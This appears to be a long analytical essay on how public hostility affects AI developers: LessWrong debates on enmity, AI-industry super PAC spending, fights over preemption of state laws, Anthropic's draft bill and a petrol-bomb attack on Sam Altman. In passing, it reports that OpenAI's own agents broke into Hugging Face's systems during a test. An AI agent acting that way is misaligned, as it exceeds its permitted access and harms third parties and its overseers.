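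Critch distinguishes enmity from conflict, which can be constructive. Parties in conflict may still look for an arrangement that suits both, but enemies generally don't, because each assumes that whatever helps the other side hurts its own. Someone promotes enmity by drawing attention to a supposed hatred in a way that makes it more likely, even if the hatred is real and he is only describing it.

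Hostility between AI developers could prevent them from agreeing to a joint pause. In a hypothetical negotiation, each of two developers values a pause that both honor at +10, a pause that the other secretly breaks at −10, and no pause at 0. A developer that is 60% confident that its rival will honor the pause expects to gain 2 by agreeing, and one that is 40% confident expects to lose 2. A few months of public insults might be enough to lower trust from 60% to 40%, and the pause would then fail even though neither developer had become less afraid of the technology.

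Critch grades how much a remark promotes enmity by how emphatic it is and who hears it. In his examples, someone privately asks Alice whether the leaders of two groups hate each other. If she says she isn't sure, she does not promote enmity. If she once tells an unconnected colleague that they basically do, she promotes it minimally. If she tells several colleagues with links to the groups, she promotes it weakly. Announcing at a meeting of both groups that the leaders obviously want to destroy each other promotes it moderately. The highest grade is for a prominent social media post telling one leader that the other hates him and wants to destroy him.

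Critch took his real example from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let officials use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate*. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch doubted that they would, but he was more surprised that hardly anyone who replied to Yudkowsky had asked whether it was wise to say this to a military leader, whether or not it was true.

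Several LessWrong users replied that enmity is often one-sided. If AI companies already see elected politicians as obstacles to remove, a politician who hasn't noticed is worse off than one who has. One user added that the aggressor has no reason to negotiate until the victim starts to fight back. Critch agreed that a warning can help people who have enemies, but said that Yudkowsky had been attacking both Amodei and Hegseth, which set the two camps against each other. Another user reread Yudkowsky's post and thought it was a warning to politicians in general about AI leaders in general.

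Such a warning could backfire even if politicians believed it. One user guessed that an angry government would be more likely to limit developers' safety measures, in the name of sovereignty, than to slow AI down. The dispute gives that guess some support, because the Pentagon objected to a restriction Anthropic had placed on its own models.

Other users defended anger because it makes people act. A group in danger may defend itself more energetically if it hates the people responsible, even if those people mean well. One user compared AI developers to a mad scientist performing life-threatening experiments on people without their consent, and argued that nobody should look for a compromise with such a person. The user also saw little point in persuading individual researchers to resign, since companies pay enough to replace them.

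A user more sympathetic to Critch answered that calling an engineer a murderer may not stop him, and may lead him to see himself as a bad person who has less reason to behave well in other ways. His friends, who might have talked him out of the work, may decide that he can't be persuaded. On this view, critics should condemn the work without claiming that it shows what kind of person he is.

Whether anger helps depends on whose cooperation a plan requires. A campaign for a law needs voters and politicians, and anger may bring voters to the polls. Other plans need the cooperation of the people the anger is aimed at, such as engineers who would have to report dangerous flaws or executives who would have to trust a rival's promise.

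Critch's weakest answer is to an objection about honesty. One user thought it obvious that Amodei and Altman's relationship had gone beyond ordinary competition. Officials attend summits and researchers design treaties on the assumption that the heads of AI companies can work together. If that is false, people need to discuss it openly, and anyone who softens the truth to keep the peace is helping those officials and researchers make bad plans. Critch had written that people can avoid promoting enmity without lying, by choosing how often and where to mention it. His grades suggest telling the officials privately. But everyone else would still have a false picture, and a community that values frankness might stop trusting people who choose when to be frank.

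Critch admitted that it is hard to judge whether the harm from a statement outweighs the benefits of open discussion. He also did not identify a dangerous decision that harsh words had caused, so his claim that they can lead to one is still a hypothesis. The discussion does show that the AI safety community is divided about hostility. One participant saw the votes on Critch's post rise and fall repeatedly, and took this as a sign of a real conflict over whether calling AI developers murderers was good.

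### An older quarrel over ethics and safety

People who study the harms of AI divided into camps before there was much of a public backlash. AI ethics researchers mostly work on existing problems, such as discrimination, invasions of privacy and misinformation, while AI safety researchers mostly work on the danger that people will lose control of much more powerful systems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in November 2022 that he had recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonymous, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other" (Häggström, 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*).

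The quarrel became more visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. The institute asked developers to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed. Some ethics researchers responded that the letter focused on speculative dangers and ignored the harm AI companies were already doing.

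According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers complain that safety researchers are a narrow elite who worry about extinction because nothing less would affect them. Safety researchers, in turn, complain that the ethics camp dismisses their arguments with insults such as "fearmongering". The groups do disagree about the facts, since ethics researchers generally think the chance of AI escaping human control in the foreseeable future is negligible. But both groups fear the effects of competition, support many of the same laws, and think that technology companies rarely take their responsibilities seriously. They dislike each other more than their policy disagreements seem to justify.

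Much of the resentment is about attention. Ethics researchers often say that talk of extinction takes publicity and money away from present harms. Häggström, who says he sympathizes mostly with the safety side, expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but nearly all such demands came from the ethics side.

The complaint may also be mistaken. Häggström describes two early attempts to test it. The first found that AI ethics seemed to gain attention and resources during the rest of 2023, after extinction dominated the news that spring. In the second, an experiment, people who had first read about AI safety became more supportive of work on ethical problems. Neither is conclusive, because many other things happened in 2023 and an experiment can't reproduce a competition for grants. But they suggest that two groups can become hostile over a shortage that one of them has partly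 imagined.

This history makes it harder to blame the backlash for divisions among developers, because academic background, friendships and competition for funding can create camps without public hostility. It also shows that some people don't fit into any camp. In 2023 Critch supported a pause, liked OpenAI, wanted governments to stop Microsoft from training large models, and thought addressing unemployment and discrimination was crucial to preventing extinction. He complained that nobody could remember his opinions because they didn't match those of any group.

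### The accelerationists

Effective accelerationism began as an online movement in 2022. Its followers want people to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. The name is a joke about effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded much of the research on AI safety. Its most powerful ally has been Marc Andreessen, who helps run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Marc Andreessen published a 7,000-word essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, in June 2023, a few months after the letter calling for a pause. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington (Shin, 2023). This is fairly good evidence that warnings about AI prompted one of its supporters to defend it publicly, but weaker evidence about whether they changed his views.

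Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed in October. He claimed that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Fortune, 2023) because AI could prevent many deaths, and he called preventing that progress "a form of murder". Some LessWrong users later considered using the same word for developers, so people on each side have accused the other of mass killing.

The manifesto also listed its enemies, including "existential risk", "tech ethics", "sustainability" and "trust and safety". 404 Media quotes Andreessen as saying that these were bad ideas, not bad people. He had grouped ethics and safety researchers, two camps that could hardly stand each other, into a single campaign against technology. If developers adopt this view, they may treat a warning about an uncontrollable model as another attack from people who dislike progress.

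Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen would have had a powerful case without the list. Hostility can reduce support for accelerationists, much as Alexander feared it would for safety advocates.

Not everyone who supports fast progress treats critics as enemies. Ege Erdil is a founder of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) begin *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They say they want to engage with those critics, although they complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument to answer. Erdil later debated the subject with Daniel Kokotajlo.

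### What Andreessen's story can prove

Andreessen has also given the most detailed account of official hostility driving someone in the AI industry into a political camp. In a January 2025 interview with *The New York Times*, excerpted in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*, he said that the Biden administration had tried to kill cryptocurrency companies, in which his firm had invested heavily, and was preparing a similar campaign against AI. In May 2024 he and Horowitz met senior White House staff. According to Andreessen, the officials said that two or three large companies would control AI under close government direction and there would be no start-ups. When he objected that nobody could ban mathematics, they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War.

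Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump two months later. On Joe Rogan's podcast that November, Andreessen called the meetings "the most alarming meetings I've ever been in", according to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*.

Andreessen has a strong interest in people believing his account of the meetings. TechCrunch (2024) noted that his firm had backed AI start-ups including xAI, Mistral and Character.AI, which would suffer if officials reserved the industry for a few giants. It added that nobody knew how the other attendees would remember the meetings. TechCrunch also reported that Altman disputed Andreessen's account, but Altman had an interest too, because OpenAI would probably have been one of the two or three companies that survived.

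The meeting cannot have created Andreessen's views on AI regulation, because he had already published two long attacks on such regulation in 2023. His break with the Democrats also began before the meeting. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he described an unspoken deal he had believed in since the 1990s, in which an entrepreneur built a company, became rich and gave the money away, and politicians and the press admired him for it. He said this deal began to break down in 2013, with arguments about hate speech and misinformation on social media. By 2018 or 2019 he had begun to wonder what was going on, and within the next few years his break with the party was complete.

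AI was also not his only reason for supporting Trump. Fortune (2024) reported that he argued when announcing his endorsement that an anti-capitalist wing of the Democratic Party threatened to tax start-ups out of existence. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* reported that in the same podcast, the two investors complained that the head of the financial markets regulator had repeatedly refused to meet them about cryptocurrency. Those grievances might have led him to support Trump even without the meeting on AI.

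A weaker version of the story is believable, in which the meeting persuaded Andreessen, who already disliked regulation and was drifting away from the Democrats, to campaign against them. That would be a case of sorting, since his views on AI, tax, cryptocurrency and free speech all came to align with one party although they have little logical connection. Dislike may have followed. Andreessen told Rogan that some Silicon Valley hosts had stopped inviting him to dinner because he supported Trump (reported in Fortune, 2024).

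However, Andreessen was reacting mainly to officials, who could stop his companies from operating. The public has much less direct power over an investor, so his account is better evidence about threats of regulation than about polls, protests or insults. He also finances AI companies rather than training models himself, so his conversion did not directly change how anyone tested a model.

Critics of Anthropic have since used the story against the company. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", Fortune (2025) reported. The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company as "one of the good guys". In March 2026 Sacks endorsed a video of Andreessen's account and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group that shared his suspicions,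 said the post had received nearly 60 million views, though such counts usually include people who only scrolled past. A company's attitude to safety had become a sign of which party it belonged to, which could make it harder for a Republican to agree with Anthropic about a dangerous model.

The alliance between accelerationists and Trump did not stay simple. 404 Media summed up its view of the bargain in the title *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, where "decel" is the accelerationists' insult for people who want to slow technology down. Techdirt argued that Trump's later plan for overseeing AI resembled the one investors had hated under Biden, but was worse. Both outlets are hostile to Trump and his backers, but their accounts suggest that political camps can change their position on AI faster than their members switch camps.

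### When rival leaders agreed

Public hostility does not appear to have pushed developers into a single defensive camp by September 2026. Their leaders had not united against restrictions, and most of those who spoke came close to supporting them. On September 2, Altman called the government's voluntary review of Astra, OpenAI's forthcoming model, a "productive process" and said that closer work with governments would matter more as AI improved, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

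Ten days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, developers to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the need to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

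Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic and implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But he also pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. He and Amodei seem to disagree more about whether companies should coordinate than about whether a company should ever wait.

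Agreement between Amodei and Altman is especially interesting because the LessWrong user had cited them as leaders who might be unable to cooperate. Two people who dislike each other can still reach the same conclusion. A promise to admit evaluators also requires little trust, far less than a joint pause would, because neither company has to rely on the other's good intentions.

It is unclear whether public opposition encouraged this agreement. The leaders had another good reason to worry, because OpenAI had reported in August that its own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. These statements came within weeks of that report, whereas years of public unease about AI had produced no similar agreement, which suggests that the incident mattered more. Public anger may still have made the incident more alarming, because executives could expect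 a second break-in to do them more harm when most voters already wanted stricter rules.

The statements may also exaggerate how much the leaders had changed. A company gives up little by supporting a slower pace until it has to delay something valuable, and each leader might hope that a common rule would restrain his rivals most. Still, the statements give little support to the fear that hostility automatically makes developers reject caution. Critch had worried in 2023 that bad treatment would have this effect on both Altman and Amodei, but after three years of growing public distrust, both were calling for more restraint.

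### Whether AI researchers form two camps

The leaders of a few companies may not speak for the thousands of people who do AI research. Katja Grace and her colleagues have surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, and reported the largest of these surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They received 2,778 responses in autumn 2023, from about 15% of the people they contacted.

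They asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred speed | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| The current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Four in five respondents chose one of the three middle answers on this scale, whereas most members of a field split into two camps would be near the ends. Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress than slower.

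Their expectations overlapped too, because many researchers took seriously the outcome they thought less likely. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

In earlier surveys, researchers became more sympathetic to safety over time. The share who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it did rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Their typical estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys. So by 2023, even after a year of open letters and warnings about extinction, researchers had not turned against safety, as Alexander feared they might.

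These surveys have important limits. People who care about AI's effects may have been more willing to answer. Many respondents worked at universities, where they were less likely to face protesters than employees of OpenAI or Anthropic were. The last survey took place before the recent rise in anger among young people and the campaigns against data centres. And the questions were about AI, so a respondent could want more safety research and still despise the activists who demand it.

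## How companies respond to attack with lobbying, security and secrecy

Developers that take safety seriously can still fight to protect their business from opponents by funding election campaigns, lobbying for weaker laws, hiring guards and telling the public less. Lobbying could raise the risk of catastrophe if it blocked rules that would make every developer more careful, and secrecy could raise it by hiding faults that outsiders might have caught.

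### Why a threatened industry organises

People threatened by a movement often organise against it, which political scientists call countermobilisation. A movement can provoke this by succeeding. Suppose a safety law would cost five companies $200 million each, and a $50 million campaign would halve its chance of passing. If the law starts with a 10% chance, the campaign saves the companies $50 million on average, which only covers its cost. If a growing movement raises the chance to 40%, the same campaign saves them $200 million on average. Strong industry opposition may therefore mean only that a movement has become a real threat, not that it has behaved badly.

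Even at 40%, each company's share of the saving is only $40 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone. The five need to pool their money, and in the United States they can do that through a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

### AI money on both sides

In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC called Leading the Future, which wants a single, light set of national rules for AI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes how it works, drawing on The Intercept's analysis of election filings. Leading the Future is modelled on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward friends in both parties and punish opponents. It supports Democrats through an affiliate called Think Big and Republicans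 through another called American Mission. A related non-profit can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

The biggest named donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The network said it had raised $125 million that year, although its main committee reported raising $50.3 million directly.

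Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The group and the network opposing it were among the biggest single-issue spenders in the midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

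| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 (two races undecided) | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is poor evidence of influence, because it spent much of its money on candidates in safe seats, many of whom had no real record on AI. Both networks also depend largely on technology money. The contest was partly a fight among AI companies and investors over how much regulation they should face. People who oppose new data centres or superintelligence had little part in it.

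### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future tried to make an example of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to be more open about safety. He also wanted mandatory independent testing and suggested a possible kill switch to stop AI development if it turned catastrophic. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* compares the campaign to Fairshake's 2024 attack on Ohio senator Sherrod Brown. Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Brown, and his defeat served as a warning to other politicians not to oppose the industry.

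The super PAC Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that sells to the military and immigration authorities, and gave little sign that the dispute was about AI safety. Yet one of the super PAC's donors, Joe Lonsdale, had helped found Palantir.

The attack brought Bores a lot of help. Groups that favoured AI safety spent more than $19 million on his behalf, including $13 million from a committee in the Public First network (NDTV Profit puts Public First's contribution at $15 million). Employees of AI companies gave his campaign more than $450,000 directly. But his main opponent, Micah Lasher, had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

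Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, with 35% to Lasher's 39%. It is hard to say how the AI industry's money affected the result. His chance of winning on a prediction market was 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and 31% the day before the vote. He may have gained more from the publicity than he lost from the advertisements. But a politician in another state might notice only that Bores wrote an AI safety law and lost after the industry spent $8 million against him.

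Lasher did not side with the industry either. He supported a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he told both AI camps, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

### What happened after the money arrived

Several industry donors pulled back before the general election. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to make the gift. Employees had objected strongly after the Bores race, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute from internal messages. Ron Conway, the only Democrat among Leading the Future's named funders, said he would not give again. Meta withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its own political effort.

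The two networks also avoided close contests. According to HR NEWS, they spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that groups linked to Leading the Future did spend $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina who was struggling to keep her seat. She lost, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate in the same election, after a campaign that drew on anger about data centres.

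Winning candidates did not always do what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then supported the kind of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. A former adviser to President Biden told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters more than pro-AI spending.

The industry still has an advantage, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most laws need 60 votes there, so even if every Democrat supports a safety bill, at least four Republicans must join them. Trump must then sign it, or Congress must override his veto. A super PAC may therefore be able to block a bill by keeping a few senators doubtful, without winning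 the public argument. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) reports that Leading the Future intends to spend again in 2028.

### Who started the fight

People in the AI safety community disagree about whether they brought this opposition on themselves. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* argues that the community has often tried to gain power, for example by helping to found three leading AI companies. It also argues that as AI becomes more important, people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will get involved, and strategies that depend on power will become harder to carry out. The essay recommends work the public can see as legitimate, such as informing people about AI.

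Other advocates think this account blames the wrong side. They argue that saying safety advocates started the conflict assumes that an unregulated industry is the natural state of things and that asking for oversight is an attack. AI companies already had a commercial reason to resist regulation, and some of their leaders disliked it on principle. Advocates may have prompted these existing opponents to act and organise. This view still leaves open whether seeking influence was a tactical mistake.

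The cryptocurrency industry offers some support for this reply. It built Fairshake to fight financial regulation, even though no movement was warning that cryptocurrency might cause human extinction. An industry with billions of dollars at stake seems likely to organise against regulators whether or not its critics are polite.

But some opponents of regulation did respond to the safety community in particular. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* describes a leaked draft that blamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for state laws. Leading the Future also chose the author of a safety law as its first target, when it could have chosen an opponent of data centres. The two accounts could therefore both be true, with commercial interest providing the money and safety laws determining the first target. Ordinary public anger seems to have mattered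 less, since the super PAC began work before the data-centre revolt of 2026.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises the community for nearly the opposite reason, arguing that safety advocates worked behind the scenes for so long that they left a vacuum for industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals to fill. If that is right, a quieter community might still have faced the same super PAC, but with fewer voters on its side.

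### Overriding the states

Much of the lobbying concerns preemption, in which a federal law cancels state laws on the same subject. A technology company would usually prefer one set of rules to fifty, even if they were equally strict. But a weak federal law that cancels strong state ones would leave developers with less oversight. In 2025 Congress considered cancelling the state laws and putting almost nothing in their place.

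Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes federal efforts to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December Trump tried to act without Congress by ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and by making states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a national standard. The framework was a non-binding "wish list", according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and proposed no new regulator.

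A lawsuit can weaken a law even if nobody wins the case. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it before any court had ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), a privacy group said the new version lacked many important safety and testing requirements. The original law was mainly about discrimination by automated systems, so replacing it probably had little effect on the risk of catastrophe. A state with a law against dangerous models might still learn from Colorado that defending its own law would be expensive.

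Compromise proposals became more favourable to the states during 2026. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal that would have moved the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. A later version, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. After the midterms, its Democratic author proposed to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. On this issue, a large industry campaign has so far been followed by a bill less favourable to the industry.

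Companies also answer demands for regulation with voluntary promises. In September 2026, leading technology companies signed an accord at the White House in which they promised internal controls and outside auditors. A company can break such a promise without breaking the law, so the accord gives a careful developer little assurance that its rivals will also be careful.

### Anthropic's draft bill

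In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer with the strongest reputation for wanting regulation, upset many of its allies. It had been circulating a draft federal law in Congress, and confirmed this on the day Politico reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would have required developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation.

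The dispute was mostly about who could stop a dangerous model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the Commerce Department would have been the only federal agency able to halt a model, and it would have needed an order from a federal judge in Washington. The model would have had to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or evasion of its developer's control. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

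Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that this brake would be too hard to use. Officials would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work, and each order would expire after 45 days. He was unsure whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within the next year would count as imminent. Similarly, a 1% chance of killing a million people amounts to 10,000 deaths on average, but a judge might reasonably say that it is not imminent.

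Wiblin could see why Anthropic wanted a high bar. The Pentagon had banned the company in February, and in June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. If the shutdown power were easy to invoke, a hostile administration could use it to punish one developer and ignore a more dangerous one. Wiblin thought power should stay with the states, or that state attorneys general should at least be able to go to the same court.

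Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had taken its damage thresholds from California law, and that the power to halt a model was great enough to need court oversight. He also pointed out that a judge could stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, not just from releasing it. He agreed that the bar could not be so high that nobody ever used the power, and promised to revise the section on state laws. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects most of it. He thinks officials should be able to halt a model first and argue in court later, because some AI accidents may be irreversible. He notes that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not have met the thresholds.

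Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical of the draft, calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock is quoted as preferring its rules on auditors' access to information. Former White House adviser David Sacks complained that the draft would cover too much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

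Anthropic has supported some AI regulation, so its record is more complicated than simple retaliation. In 2025 it annoyed the White House by lobbying against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*). It also supported SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish safety policies and report serious incidents within 15 days (The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* covers its reasons). The 2026 draft would have cancelled parts of such laws. Anthropic seems willing to accept disclosure rules but much more wary of officials who could shut it down. That wariness comes more from its fights with the Trump administration than from public hostility.

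### The attack on Altman's home

The petrol bomb thrown at Altman's home in April set fire to a gate but injured nobody. Less than an hour later, prosecutors allege, the attacker struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas, who has pleaded not guilty. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction" from AI. The document also threatened Altman and, according to the authorities, advocated killing.

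Groups that warn about extinction from AI condemned the attack. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, said the suspect had no role in the organisation. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted around 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but one was "ambiguous". Altman published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it might deter the next attacker. He wrote that fear of AI was justified, but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

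AI executives can't easily blame this rhetoric on their critics, because they have issued similar warnings themselves. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. In his victory speech in November, the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff complained that technology leaders build bunkers while warning that their own product might end humanity. If such warnings can inspire violence, the executives share some responsibility with the campaigners.

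Saying that a technology may kill everyone is different, though, from saying that the people who build it deserve to die. A campaigner can make the first claim as forcefully as Altman has and still reject violence. One attack also can't show how often warnings lead to violence, since millions of people have heard the same warnings and hurt nobody.

Many threats against AI companies come from grievances unrelated to extinction, which would remain even if safety advocates stopped mentioning it. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* examined police records of such threats, in an article that the Hindustan Times republished. One man allegedly threatened to skin the children of Anthropic's employees because he believed the company had stolen his work. Another said he would bring a pistol to the company's office because he could not reach a human about a refund.

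### Guards and careful words

The *Journal* also found that 38.1% of the technology companies in the S&P 500 disclosed spending on protection for executives in 2025, up from 26.8% in 2021. Palantir's spending rose by 150% in a year to nearly $3 million, and Oracle's by 85.5% to $5.6 million. Liferaft, a firm that monitors online threats, counted seven times as many threats against AI leaders and data centres in May 2026 as in late February. The number fell slightly in June.

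These figures are imperfect evidence of growing danger. The spending came before the attack on Altman's home, and companies in many industries hired more guards after a gunman killed the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. Liferaft also sells protection against the threats it counts. Even so, the danger has probably increased, and security staff at the companies now discourage ordinary employees from wearing company logos.

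Spending $5 million on bodyguards is too little to slow down a company that spends billions of dollars on chips. The *Journal* found that developers were still building more sophisticated models. The clearest change was in what their leaders said. Some avoided talking about AI at all, to escape attention, and others who had warned that it would destroy jobs began to emphasise its benefits. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, explained that people "go for the pitchfork" when they hear that their job will disappear.

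If executives stop warning about unemployment while still expecting it, the public loses forecasts that governments could use to prepare. In 2025, for example, Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. A company that replaces such forecasts with cheerful advertising may face fewer protests now but angrier ones later.

### Whether companies hide more danger

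It would matter less for catastrophic risk if companies kept quiet about jobs than if they kept quiet about dangerous models. So far, hostility does not seem to have made them generally silent about danger. Altman and Amodei called for a slower pace after months of threats, and OpenAI had reported a break-in by its own agents.

Companies show signs of becoming more secretive internally. According to Wiblin, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings that autumn and gave each a different, weak reason. It later cited a larger breach of trust without explaining it, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the dismissals began with an investigation into leaks. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a leak can expose technical secrets as well as safety problems. But employees who see safety researchers fired this way may not raise their own concerns, even internally.

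A hostile public can also unintentionally punish companies for reporting accidents. Suppose two developers each have six serious accidents in a year, and one reports all six while the other reports one. Readers who judge by the headlines will think the first company is six times as dangerous. Its executives will probably receive more threats and its customers may leave, so it has a reason to report less the next year. A law that makes both companies report removes much of that penalty, which is a good argument for rules like those in SB 53. An angry public may therefore get more openness by demanding such rules than by attacking whichever company has admitted a mistake.

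### What British animal researchers learned

British scientists who experimented on animals faced a far more violent campaign. From 1999 activists tried to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals, by harassing its staff, banks and suppliers. In 2001 attackers beat its managing director with pickaxe handles. Others dug up and stole the body of a woman whose relatives bred guinea pigs for laboratories. Cambridge University abandoned plans for a primate research centre in 2004, partly because of the cost of security. Oxford finished a new animal laboratory but kept the builders' names secret.

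Many institutions responded by saying as little as possible about their work. This protected individuals, but it left activists to describe the experiments to the public. Institutions became more open after Parliament created new offences in 2005 and courts jailed leading extremists. In 2014, 72 organisations signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, promising to explain when, how and why they used animals.

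The order of events suggests that people find it easier to be open once they feel safe. Peaceful opponents of animal testing remained free to campaign throughout, which suggests that a government can protect researchers from violence without protecting them from criticism. AI developers might likewise speak more freely about danger if the police dealt firmly with threats and nobody treated ordinary critics as accomplices.

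However, secrecy was less dangerous in the British case, because animal researchers needed government licences and had to admit inspectors even when they told the public nothing. American AI developers have far fewer such duties, so when one of them tells the public less, officials may also know much less about its models.

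## When public pressure has made developers more careful

Developers sometimes respond to public hostility by doing part of what their critics ask. Such a concession reduces the risk of catastrophe only if it changes how a company builds, tests or guards its most capable models, and only while the company keeps to it. Several of the best-known concessions since 2018 had little to do with those models, and Google later withdrew one of the most important concessions.

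### Why a company gives way

A company has a reason to give in to its critics when refusing would hurt it more than giving in would. Critics can punish a company that refuses by driving away its customers or staff, alarming its investors, suing it or persuading politicians to regulate it.

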